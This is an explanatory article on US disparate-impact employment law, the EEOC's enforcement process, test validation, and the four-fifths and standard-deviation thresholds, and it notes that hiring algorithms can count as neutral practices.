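# Disparate impact law and the EEOC: why agencies bring fewer cases than the law allows, and what that means for hiring algorithms

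## What is disparate impact, and who enforces the law against it?

Disparate impact is a doctrine of US employment discrimination law. It makes an employer liable for a rule that treats everyone alike but excludes one protected group far more than another, unless the employer can justify the rule by the needs of the job. Protected groups are defined by traits such as race, sex, religion, national origin, age over 40 or disability. An employer can be liable without intending to discriminate. The US Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute against discrimination at work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the agency chiefly responsible for Title VII.

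### Griggs v. Duke Power

Duke Power ran the Dan River Steam Station, a power plant in Eden, North Carolina. According to the U.S. government's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which supported the workers before the Court, the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department until the mid-1960s. The best jobs there paid less than the worst jobs in the four operating departments, where all the workers were white. No Black worker moved out of the Labor Department until August 1966.

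In 1955, Duke Power began requiring a high school diploma for jobs outside its Labor department. White workers who already held those jobs without a diploma kept them, and some were later promoted, according to the North Carolina African American Heritage Commission's *Griggs v. Duke Power*. In July 1965, on the day Title VII took effect, the company also began requiring new hires for the better departments to earn satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests. Neither test measured whether a person could learn or do a particular job at the plant.

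Willie Griggs and twelve other Black employees sued Duke Power Company, and a trial judge dismissed the case. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1970), a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, ruled for six of the employees but otherwise found no violation, because it saw no sign that the company had adopted the requirements in order to discriminate.

The Supreme Court reversed on that point without dissent. It relied on 1960 census figures for North Carolina, which showed that 34 percent of white men had completed high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. A diploma rule therefore left Black men eligible at about a third of the rate of white men. The company had no evidence that either the diploma or the tests predicted job performance, and white employees without diplomas were doing the work well enough. The Court accepted the lower courts' finding that Duke Power had not acted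 from a discriminatory motive, but held that good intent did not save hiring procedures that worked as "built-in headwinds" against a group and had no connection with the job.

Duke Power also argued that the text of Title VII protected its tests. The law lets an employer use a professionally developed ability test, provided the test is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". The Court, following the EEOC's guidelines, read this clause as protecting only tests that relate to the job. Employers could still use tests and diplomas, but any that shut out one group had to relate to the work.

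The EEOC held this theory before the Court relied on the agency and adopted it, a history that critics of the doctrine stress. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, cites a 1968 article by Samuel Jackson, then an EEOC commissioner. Jackson wrote that a neutral criterion with a demonstrable racial effect and no convincing business motive was unlawful. The office, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, regards this as an invention. Title VII bars adverse action "because of" a person's race or sex, and the office reads those words as referring to motive. The objection has some force as a reading of the 1964 text, but it is weaker as a reading of current law because Congress has since voted on the question.

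### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court described disparate impact as covering employment practices that are not intended to discriminate but disproportionately harm minorities. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a protected trait.

If a manager hiring drivers for a delivery company throws away women's applications because he thinks women are too weak for the work, that is disparate treatment, and a woman who proves it wins whatever the company's hiring statistics show. If he has no view about women but requires every applicant to lift a 50-kilogram crate, and 80 of 100 men pass but only 30 of 100 women do, the test has a disparate impact. Whether it is unlawful depends on the job. If the drivers handle 50-kilogram crates every day, the company may keep the test.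 If the heaviest parcel weighs 15 kilograms, the test excludes 70 women for lacking strength the job doesn't require, and the company is liable even though the manager didn't intend to discriminate.

An employer can defend against a disparate impact claim by showing that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with the needs of the business. This defence, called business necessity, is not available against a claim of intentional discrimination. A worker who proves only disparate impact can get back pay, the job itself or an order that the employer drop the practice. Compensatory and punitive damages, which are capped by statute, require proof of intent.

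### What Congress added

For twenty years, disparate impact doctrine rested on the Supreme Court's reading of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whose text did not mention it. In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, and Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A worker must now show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does, the worker can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. Under one exception, a rule against hiring people who currently use illegal drugs is unlawful only if the employer adopts or applies it with intent to discriminate.

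The statute does not define how large a disparity has to be or what "business necessity" requires in practice. Congress left both questions to the courts and, less formally, to the agencies.

Workers can also bring disparate impact claims under laws other than Title VII. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed them under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over, though in a weaker form. The employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The older police officers who brought the case lost. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bars employers from using tests or standards that screen out people with disabilities, unless those tests or standards are job related and consistent with business necessity.

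### The EEOC and the path of a charge

The President fills the EEOC's five seats, with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms. No more than three members may belong to one party, and three make a quorum. A general counsel, whom the President also appoints, runs the agency's lawsuits.

The Commission votes as a body on formal guidance and certain categories of lawsuit, so it matters whether it has a quorum. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed two Democratic commissioners and left two members, and regained it that October, when the Senate confirmed Brittany Panuccio (Bloomberg Government, *Reestablished EEOC Quorum Means New Push for Trump Policies*, 2025). In early 2026, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck (2026), the Commission had two Republicans, Panuccio and the chair, Andrea Lucas, and one Democrat, Kalpana Kotagal.

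The EEOC cannot fine a private employer or order one to scrap a test. Only a court can do that, and the agency could not sue employers until 1972. It also cannot issue binding rules about what counts as discrimination under Title VII, because Congress let it make only procedural rules under that law. Courts may therefore follow or reject its guidelines on hiring tests. But the guidelines can protect employers, who have a complete defence for actions taken in good-faith reliance on a written EEOC interpretation, even if the agency later withdraws the interpretation or a court finds it invalid.

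Nearly all of the EEOC's work starts with a charge, the sworn complaint that a worker must normally file with the agency before suing under Title VII. Title VII covers employment agencies, unions, and employers with fifteen or more employees. The worker has 180 days from the discriminatory act to file, or 300 days if they first went to a state or local agency that handles the same kind of complaint. An EEOC commissioner may also file a charge, which lets the agency examine a practice that no worker has complained about.

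The EEOC must tell the employer about the charge within ten days and must investigate. It can demand documents and go to court to enforce a subpoena. After investigating, it decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred. If it finds none, it dismisses the charge. Otherwise, it notifies both sides by letter and invites them to conciliation, an informal and confidential negotiation over a remedy. Anyone who makes public what was said there without the written consent of the people concerned risks a fine of $1,000 or a year in prison.

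Under the statute, the Commission "shall" investigate a charge and "shall" attempt conciliation after finding cause. If conciliation fails, it "may" bring a civil action, but the provision does not require it to take any given case to court.

A worker can sue even if the EEOC decides not to. When the EEOC dismisses a charge, or decides not to sue after finding cause, it issues a right-to-sue notice, which closes the charge and gives the worker 90 days to file a lawsuit. A worker can also request the notice, generally after waiting 180 days, and the EEOC sometimes agrees to send it sooner. Disability claims also require the notice. Age claims do not, and the worker can sue 60 days after filing the charge.

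The notice is a procedural step and does not reflect a view of the merits. Someone whose charge the EEOC rejected can still sue and win, and the judge decides the case afresh. Congress also allowed courts to appoint a lawyer for private plaintiffs and to order a losing employer to pay their legal fees, including those of experts. Expert fees can be a large part of the bill in disparate-impact cases, which usually rely on statistics. The EEOC may also ask the court for permission to join a private suit that it certifies is of general public importance.

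### Suits against state and local governments

Title VII also covers state and local employers, such as police forces, fire departments and public schools, but only the Justice Department, not the EEOC, can sue them under it. According to the two agencies' *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), the EEOC receives the charge, investigates and tries conciliation, as it would with a private company. If conciliation fails, it sends the file to the Employment Litigation Section of the department's Civil Rights Division, which may investigate further and then either sues or sends the worker a right-to-sue notice.

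If a Black applicant fails a city's written firefighter exam and believes it has nothing to do with fighting fires, the applicant files a charge with the EEOC, but only the Justice Department can sue the city on behalf of the federal government. The department can also investigate a state or local employer without a charge, and sue if it has reason to believe there is a pattern or practice of discrimination.

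The split follows the statutes, so if a city discriminates by both race and age, the Justice Department can sue only over race and the EEOC only over age. The department can also disagree with the EEOC about a case. Under the agencies' agreement, the standards for bringing a lawsuit need not match those for finding reasonable cause, and litigation decisions may rest on factors other than the strength of the case.

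### A broad law and few lawsuits

The EEOC can take disparate-impact claims to court against private employers, the Justice Department can do so against state and local employers, and workers can sue either. These claims could cover a very wide range of practices, because any test, credential, background check or physical standard that employers apply to large numbers of people is likely to produce different pass rates for different groups. The Office of Legal Counsel, which opposes the doctrine, complains that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some protected group. Defenders would answer that most such practices are easy to justify, and that a claim succeeds only against those the employer cannot justify.

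Federal lawsuits are few by comparison. Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, counted about 97 merits suits by the EEOC in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, roughly the same as the year before. Merits suits allege discrimination rather than only enforcing a subpoena, and the 97 cover every kind of discrimination the agency handles nationwide. Hardly any can concern disparate impact, since the EEOC stopped pursuing nearly all such claims in September 2025. In October 2026 it also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the agency brought few disparate impact cases under earlier administrations too, including those that supported the doctrine, so a change of president cannot fully explain the low number.

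Meanwhile, employers have been using hiring algorithms for more of their selection decisions. These algorithms are software that scores, ranks, matches or screens job applicants, whether or not it uses machine learning. Such software is a neutral practice in the sense of *Griggs* because it applies one procedure to everybody, and usually no one can identify a person who meant to exclude anyone. Duke Power's diploma rule applied at a single plant, and the men it kept in the Labor Department knew what the rule was. By contrast, a vendor can sell the same screening software to hundreds of employers, and rejected applicants may never learn that a program made the decision.

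## How is a disparate-impact claim proved and defended in court?

Courts today apply a three-step test from the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, which added 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k) to Title VII. The plaintiff, who may be a rejected applicant or the EEOC, must first prove that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then prove business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff must prove that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. A judge normally decides all three steps. A jury is involved only if the plaintiff also alleges intentional discrimination and seeks damages, and it decides only that part of the case.

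Suppose a parcel company uses the 50-kilogram crate test described earlier to hire truck loaders at its warehouse, and men and women pass at the rates given there. Almost all the parcels weigh less than 20 kilograms, but a few each week weigh 40, and the loaders have trolleys and can ask each other for help. A woman who failed the test files a charge, gets her right-to-sue notice and sues.

### Proving that a practice causes the disparity

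Her first step is easy because the company uses a single test and anyone can count who passes. Courts mostly rely on statistical tests to decide whether a gap is large enough, and a gap between pass rates of 80 percent and 30 percent would satisfy nearly any court.

A real strength test produced an even wider gap. In the Eighth Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Dial Corporation* (2006), the employer ran a canned-meat plant in Fort Madison, Iowa, where sausage packing workers lifted and carried up to 18,000 pounds a day. In 2000, Dial began making applicants spend seven minutes carrying a 35-pound bar between two frames and loading it onto them. While Dial used the test, 97 percent of the men and 38 percent of the women passed. Women's share of new hires fell from 46 percent in the three years before the test to 15 percent afterwards. Dial had changed nothing else about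 its hiring, so the EEOC could trace the drop to the test.

The statistics are not always so clear. Mondaq's *Double Denial in Disparate Impact Litigation* describes a later EEOC suit over a strength test, in which both sides asked the judge to rule for them before trial based on their experts' figures. The judge denied both requests.

A disparate-impact claim is harder to prove when an employer uses several practices at once. That was the situation in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), which involved two companies that ran salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska. Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled cannery-line jobs, while white workers held most of the other jobs, nearly all of which paid more. The two groups slept in separate dormitories and ate in separate mess halls. The cannery workers sued in 1974, blaming the racial division of jobs on practices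 that included nepotism, separate hiring channels, a preference for rehiring former employees and not promoting from within.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the workers' statistics by five votes to four. The workers had compared the racial make-up of the cannery jobs with that of the better jobs, but many of the better jobs were for people such as engineers, accountants and boat captains, and the cannery workers were a poor guide to who was qualified for them. The majority held that a plaintiff should generally compare the people in the disputed jobs with the qualified people in the labour market, or with qualified applicants. It reasoned that otherwise any employer with a racially imbalanced department could have to defend its hiring methods in court, and many would adopt quotas to avoid that.

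The majority also required plaintiffs to show that each practice they challenged had a significant disparate effect of its own, so an overall imbalance was not enough. It thought plaintiffs could meet this burden because they can demand an employer's records, and because the Uniform Guidelines, the federal agencies' 1978 rules on hiring tests, require employers to keep figures on how their selection procedures affect each group. But the majority conceded in a footnote that this duty might not apply to seasonal jobs like the cannery workers'. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought practice-by-practice proof was impossible in this case.

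Employers cannot rely on overall results either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Court held that a racially balanced outcome does not excuse a test that shuts out one group earlier in the hiring process. If the parcel company offset its crate test by favouring women at interview and hired equal numbers of men and women, the woman who failed the test would still have a claim.

Congress kept the specific-practice requirement in 1991 but made one exception. If the plaintiff can show that the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Suppose the warehouse manager watches the lift, chats with the applicant, glances at a reference and writes down a single mark out of ten, without recording how much each part counted. Nobody could tell which part kept women out, so the applicant could challenge the mark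 as a whole. If the company recorded a result for each stage, she would have to show which stage kept women out.

The memorandum that Congress designated as the Act's only usable legislative history on this point cites the height and weight minimums in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) as an example. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which together ruled out about 41 percent of women and less than 1 percent of men. A court may consider the two rules together because both were meant to measure strength. The state lost because it had no evidence linking height and weight to the strength it said the job needed, and the Court observed that the state could have tested strength directly.

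The employer can also end the case early. Under the 1991 Act, an employer does not have to justify a practice if it proves that the practice does not cause the disparity.

### Decisions left to a manager's judgement

*Griggs* concerned a diploma rule and standardised tests, and courts disagreed for years about whether the doctrine also covered managers' discretionary decisions. Clara Watson's case settled the question. Fort Worth Bank & Trust in Texas hired Watson, a Black woman, in 1973 and made her a teller in January 1976, according to the U.S. government's brief in her case. She later applied for four supervisory jobs, and each went to a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria for these promotions and left the choice to its supervisors, who were white.

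Watson argued that this system had a disparate impact on Black employees. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the lower courts refused to apply disparate impact analysis to a discretionary promotion system, so she had to prove that the bank discriminated intentionally, which she failed to do.

In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), all eight Justices who took part agreed that disparate impact analysis covers subjective decisions. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court on this point, reasoned that an employer could otherwise escape *Griggs* altogether by adding an interview to its test and leaving the final choice to a manager. She also pointed out that supervisors who mean no harm may still act on unconscious stereotypes. The ruling allowed a very large class of claims, since most promotions depend at least partly on somebody's opinion. But it is hard to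 prove that a supervisor's judgement caused a disparity when the employer kept no record of the reasons, and *Wards Cove* made it harder a year later.

### Who has to persuade the judge

In *Griggs*, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had put on the employer the burden of showing a "manifest relationship" between a requirement and the job. The Justices in *Watson* split four to four over how much an employer must prove, and *Wards Cove* resolved the split in favour of employers. The *Wards Cove* majority read Burger's phrase and others like it to mean that the employer had only to produce some evidence of a business justification. The plaintiff then had to persuade the judge that the justification was inadequate.

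Lawyers call these the burden of production and the burden of persuasion, and the difference decides close cases. Suppose the parcel company's expert testifies that people who can lift 50 kilograms load trucks faster, the applicant's expert testifies that they don't, and the judge finds them equally convincing. Under *Wards Cove* the company wins, because the applicant has to persuade the judge that the test is unjustified. Since 1991 the law has instead required the company to persuade the judge that the test is justified, so the applicant wins.

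Congress made this change by defining "demonstrate" in Title VII as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. An employer must now meet both burdens to show that its practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Congress also found that *Wards Cove* had weakened federal civil rights protections. But the Act included an exemption, based on filing dates, that in practice left the cannery workers' own lawsuit under the old rules.

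### Validation

An employer usually justifies a test by validating it, which means gathering evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. The Uniform Guidelines list three ways to do this. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to the Guidelines but sets out their definitions of the three methods. The EEOC is rescinding its part of them, but courts have used the Guidelines' terms for decades.

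Criterion-related validation uses data to show that test scores predict, or are associated with, some measure of job performance. The parcel company could give the crate test to 200 applicants, hire them all whatever their scores, and check a year later whether those who lifted more also loaded more parcels or hurt themselves less often. The relationship is usually measured by a correlation, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The Guidelines generally call for a relationship strong enough that chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty. Few employers will hire people who fail a test just to see how they do, so most test their existing workers instead. This is cheaper but can mislead, since those workers have already passed some kind of selection.

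Content validation requires evidence that the test is a fair sample of the work. A typing test for a typist is the standard example. The parcel company could ask applicants to load a mock truck with ordinary parcels at the pace of a normal shift. This method doesn't suit tests of broad traits such as intelligence or personality, because those tests don't sample any particular task.

For construct validation, the employer must show that a test measures an underlying characteristic that matters for success in the job. If the company replaced the crate with a machine that measures grip, it would need evidence that the machine measures strength reliably and that strength separates good loaders from poor ones. The Guidelines describe this method as arduous and requiring a series of studies.

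In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court considered how good a validation study has to be. The company used two tests of general ability to choose workers for skilled jobs at its North Carolina paper mill. Shortly before the trial, it hired an industrial psychologist to compare current employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings. The supervisors had compared workers in pairs and picked the better one, with no clear standard for what "better" meant. The scores matched the rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others. Nearly all the workers in the study were experienced and white, while the people who had to take the tests were often new, young and Black.

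In *Albemarle*, the Court found the company's hasty study defective, which meant employers could not count on such a study to defend a test. It gave great deference to the EEOC's guidelines of the time and held the company to them, though they were not binding law. It also held that an employer's good faith is not enough reason to deny workers back pay.

Dial claimed both content and criterion-related validity and failed on both. Its expert in work physiology testified that the test closely resembled the job. But the EEOC's expert found that applicants made about six lifts a minute, usually without a break, while the plant's workers averaged 1.25 and rested in between. Dial also argued that injuries had fallen sharply after it introduced the test. But injuries had been falling since 1998, two years before the test, after the company lowered the height of its machines and began rotating jobs.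 In two of the three years before the test, women had been injured less often than men. Dial did not convince the judge that the test, rather than the other measures, had made the plant safer.

The judgment required Dial to pay about $3.3 million to 52 rejected women, according to the EEOC. Even women who had been unable to finish the test received a share, because the test was harder than the job. A jury also found that Dial had discriminated intentionally from April 2001. By then the company knew how many women the test was excluding and kept using it, so the same practice supported both the disparate-impact claim and the intentional discrimination claim.

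Even a valid test can have an unjustified pass mark. A lifting test may predict who will be a good loader, but that doesn't show that the pass mark should be 50 kilograms rather than 30. Under the Guidelines, employers should normally set cutoffs in line with the acceptable performance of people already in the job.

Formal validation is demanding. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, which it considers far more than Title VII requires. Courts have been less strict. The Eighth Circuit, for example, accepts a validity study as sufficient proof but doesn't require one if the employer can otherwise show that the procedure is related to safe and efficient work.

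### Less discriminatory alternatives

If the parcel company justifies its crate test, the applicant can propose an alternative. She might suggest a 40-kilogram crate, as heavy as anything in the warehouse, or letting applicants use a trolley, as the loaders do. She must show that the alternative would reduce the disparity and serve the company's purpose, and that the company refuses to adopt it.

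This step comes from *Albemarle*, where the Court said that a worker could win by showing that other selection devices would serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar racial effect. That showing was evidence that the employer was using its test as a pretext for discrimination. In 1991, Congress dropped any need to prove pretext but otherwise kept the rule on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*.

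That date leaves it unclear whether an alternative's cost matters. In *Wards Cove*, decided one day after the date Congress chose, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an alternative must be "equally effective" and that cost is relevant to whether it is. Employers can argue that the same idea already appeared in *Watson*, but only three other Justices joined that part of O'Connor's opinion, so it was not a holding of the Court. The Office of Legal Counsel still reads the statute as requiring alternatives to be equally effective, taking cost into account. If that is right, the parcel company could reject a trolley test because it takes ten minutes longer per applicant.

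The 1991 Act prohibits employers from remedying a disparate impact by adjusting test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. The parcel company can lower its pass mark to 30 kilograms for everyone, but it can't keep 50 for men and set 30 for women. Courts have allowed some leeway for fitness tests. In 2016 the Fourth Circuit accepted different push-up standards for male and female FBI trainees, reasoning that the two standards could demand equal fitness.

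The line between the second and third steps is not always clear. Dial argued on appeal that the trial judge had wrongly made it prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, which is the plaintiff's burden. The Eighth Circuit replied that the case had never reached the third step because Dial had not proved that its test was necessary. That proof includes showing a need for the test, and Dial had not shown that its other safety measures could not have produced the same results. Under that approach, an employer has to address at least the obvious alternatives while defending its practice.

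### Age claims

The 1991 amendments cover race, colour, religion, sex and national origin but not age, which leaves the age test easier on employers.

In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), police officers in Jackson, Mississippi, challenged a city pay plan. The plan raised everyone's pay but gave proportionately larger raises to officers with less than five years' service, to match what neighbouring forces paid. Most officers over 40 had served longer than that. The Supreme Court held that *Wards Cove* still governs what older workers must prove, because Congress had overridden that decision only for Title VII. The officers lost partly because they attacked the plan in general without identifying a specific practice within it that harmed them.

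They also lost because matching the market was a reasonable factor other than age. An employer with a reasonable method does not have to consider whether another method would hurt older workers less, so the third step does not apply. If older applicants failed the crate test far more often than younger ones, the parcel company could defend the test by showing that it was a reasonable way to find strong loaders, even if a lighter crate would have worked as well.

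The Court held in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008) that the employer does have to prove this defence. The case concerned a round of layoffs in which managers had scored their staff on performance, flexibility and critical skills. Of the 31 people laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old.

Job applicants may not be able to bring a disparate-impact claim over age. The relevant clause of the age statute refers to an employer's "employees", whereas the matching clause of Title VII has also covered "applicants for employment" since Congress amended it in 1972. The Eleventh Circuit in 2016 and the Seventh Circuit in 2019 concluded that outside applicants could sue over age only for intentional discrimination. The Justice Department's objections to disparate impact don't extend to age, since the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left the age statute out of its opinion.

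### Disability claims

A disabled applicant doesn't need statistics. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers tests and standards that screen out, or tend to screen out, "an individual with a disability" as well as those that screen out a class of disabled people. Disabilities vary so much that comparing pass rates would often be meaningless. An applicant with one hand who fails the crate test because of it can therefore make out a claim, even if no other one-handed person has ever applied.

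The employer's defence is also narrower, because it must show both business necessity and that the person could not do the work with a reasonable accommodation. If a $40 shoulder strap would let the applicant load every parcel in the warehouse, the employer would probably lose.

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, as under Title VII, plaintiffs cannot recover compensatory or punitive damages for disparate impact alone. But Congress allowed these damages when an employer fails to make a reasonable accommodation, unless the employer made a good-faith effort to find one. Lawyers for disabled applicants therefore have a reason to claim failure to accommodate as well as disparate impact.

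### How strict is "business necessity"?

Neither Title VII nor the disability statute defines "business necessity". Congress declared in 1991 that it was codifying the concept as it stood in *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*, but those decisions are inconsistent. *Griggs* used "business necessity", "manifest relationship" and "related to job performance" almost interchangeably, and a later decision referred to practices that significantly serve an employer's goals.

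The *Wards Cove* majority relied on these same cases when it concluded that a practice need not be essential, as long as it serves the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way". Congress therefore didn't create a clear standard by rejecting *Wards Cove* and returning to those cases. It also limited judges to one memorandum as legislative history, and that memorandum merely repeats the reference to *Griggs*.

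The Third Circuit adopted a strict reading of business necessity in *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999). SEPTA, the Philadelphia area's transit authority, required applicants for its police force to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes. In 1991 about 12 percent of women passed, compared with about 60 percent of men. SEPTA argued that fitter officers are better officers, but the court held that an employer must show that its cutoff measures the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully. Otherwise, it feared, an employer could justify any cutoff, however high, by arguing that more is better. SEPTA later met this standard. At another trial it produced evidence that people who failed the run seldom met its benchmarks for police work, and in 2002 the same court ruled in its favour.

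Other courts have asked for less, especially when mistakes could kill someone. In *Spurlock v. United Airlines* (1972), the Tenth Circuit let an airline require a college degree and 500 hours of flight time from trainee flight officers, and held that an employer's burden lightens as the job demands more skill and the risks of a bad hire grow. The Eighth Circuit asks whether a hiring requirement is related to "safe and efficient job performance", a looser standard than minimum qualifications.

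Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under President Biden, describes the underlying question in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) as whether a screening device measures what the job requires. That leaves open the hard part, which is deciding what a job requires, and employers and courts can disagree about it. The Office of Legal Counsel adopted the loosest reading in June 2026, under which a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private claims. Judges therefore remain free to reject it.

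The parcel company's crate test could survive under one standard and fail under another. In the Third Circuit, the company would have to show that people who can't lift 50 kilograms can't load its trucks properly, which would be hard because its heaviest parcel weighs 40 and loaders have a trolley. If a judge asked only whether the test serves the business in a significant way, the company could argue that stronger loaders work faster and that a margin of 10 kilograms prevents injuries. It might well win if it had data to support either point.

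## How large a disparity makes an agency act, and how does that differ from the legal test?

An employer can lose a disparate-impact case over a gap that no federal agency would ordinarily have pursued. In August 1978 the EEOC, the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission, whose role in federal hiring now belongs to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), jointly issued the Uniform Guidelines, which describe when the agencies will act. Much of the text concerns validation, but section 4 covers when the agencies will treat a hiring procedure as having an adverse impact in the first place.

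Under section 3 of the Guidelines, the agencies consider any procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group to be discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or can justify it in another way the Guidelines allow. An employer whose figures show no adverse impact under section 4 ordinarily doesn't have to validate its procedures.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is in paragraph D of 29 CFR 1607.4 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The agencies divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get an impact ratio. They generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, and generally don't if the ratio is above that. The parcel company's crate test, which 80 percent of men and 30 percent of women passed, has an impact ratio of 0.375, well below 0.8. If 68 percent of women had passed, the ratio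 would have been 0.85 and the agencies would ordinarily not have acted on the test.

Because the four-fifths rule uses a ratio, the gap it allows grows with the pass rate. If a company hires 2 percent of its male applicants and 1.5 percent of its female applicants, the ratio is 0.75, so a gap of half a percentage point is enough to trigger the rule. If 99 percent of men pass a background check, the rule applies only when the women's rate falls below about 79 percent.

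Paragraph D also has exceptions for gaps on either side of the threshold. A smaller gap can still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's own conduct has discouraged one group from applying. For example, a warehouse known locally for turning women away may get applications only from unusually strong women, who then pass at nearly the men's rate. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female applicants atypical. When the numbers show a disparity but are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider the procedure's results over a longer period or at another employer.

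The Guidelines call for employers to record the effects of their selection procedures by race and sex. If an employer has no such records and employs fewer people from a group than expected from the relevant labour market, the agencies may infer that its hiring has an adverse impact.

Paragraph D describes what the "Federal enforcement agencies" will "generally" regard as evidence of adverse impact, but it does not define a violation of Title VII. Its exceptions also let the agencies depart from the rule in either direction. The agencies wrote in questions and answers published in 1979 that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition". Judges have quoted that disclaimer against employers, notably in the First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the leading case on whether a gap can be too small to sue over.

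### Standard deviations

Title VII gives no figure either, and judges have mostly taken their threshold from statistics. They ask how often chance alone would produce a gap this wide if both groups had the same prospects. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about the exclusion of Mexican Americans from grand juries in a Texas county, the Supreme Court said a social scientist would doubt that selection was random if the result was more than "two or three standard deviations" from the expected number. The Court used the same measure that year in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, which concerned the hiring of Black teachers near St Louis.

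Both cases were about intentional discrimination, but lower courts applied the same test to disparate impact. The First Circuit remarked that "two or three" is an awkward threshold, because any number greater than three is also greater than two. Most federal courts now look for a gap of about 1.96 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in twenty, and larger gaps are called statistically significant.

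To compare two groups, a statistician divides the difference between their selection rates by the amount that difference would typically vary through luck. Statisticians call the divisor a standard error, though courts usually say standard deviation. If p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for everyone together, then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

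and z is the gap in standard deviations. Suppose a restaurant and a national retailer both hire men at a higher rate than women.

| | Restaurant | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) |
| Women hired | 7 of 20 (35%) | 4,500 of 10,000 (45%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90 |
| Rate for both groups together (p) | 17 / 40 = 0.425 | 9,500 / 20,000 = 0.475 |
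| Standard error | √(0.425 × 0.575 × 0.1) = 0.156 | √(0.475 × 0.525 × 0.0002) = 0.00706 |
| z | 0.15 / 0.156 = 0.96 | 0.05 / 0.00706 = 7.1 |

The restaurant's ratio is below four-fifths, so under the rule its figures are evidence of adverse impact. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about one hiring round out of three. If the restaurant had hired one more woman, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the rule would not have applied. The retailer's ratio is well above four-fifths, but the probability of its gap arising by chance is less than one in a hundred billion. The retailer hired 500 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate, while the restaurant hired three fewer.

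So the rule flags the restaurant but not the retailer, while a court would normally do the opposite because the retailer had far more applicants. At the restaurant's percentages, the gap would reach 1.96 standard deviations with about 84 applicants of each sex. At the retailer's percentages, it would take about 770 of each.

An agency lawyer who read all of paragraph D could reach the same result as the court. The restaurant fits the exception for small numbers, and the retailer might fit the exception for smaller gaps that are both statistically and practically significant. That depends on whether five percentage points matter in practice, and the Guidelines give no method for deciding.

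### Can a gap be too small to sue over?

The Boston Police Department made the retailer's argument in court. From 1999 it tested its officers' and cadets' hair for drugs every year. Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine (about 1.3 percent), compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white ones (about 0.3 percent).

Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them officers the department had fired, sued and denied using cocaine. Their experts testified that cocaine binds to melanin, which tends to be more plentiful in Black people's hair, so powder from the surroundings could cause a positive test. The department's experts cited studies in which urine and blood tests showed the same racial pattern.

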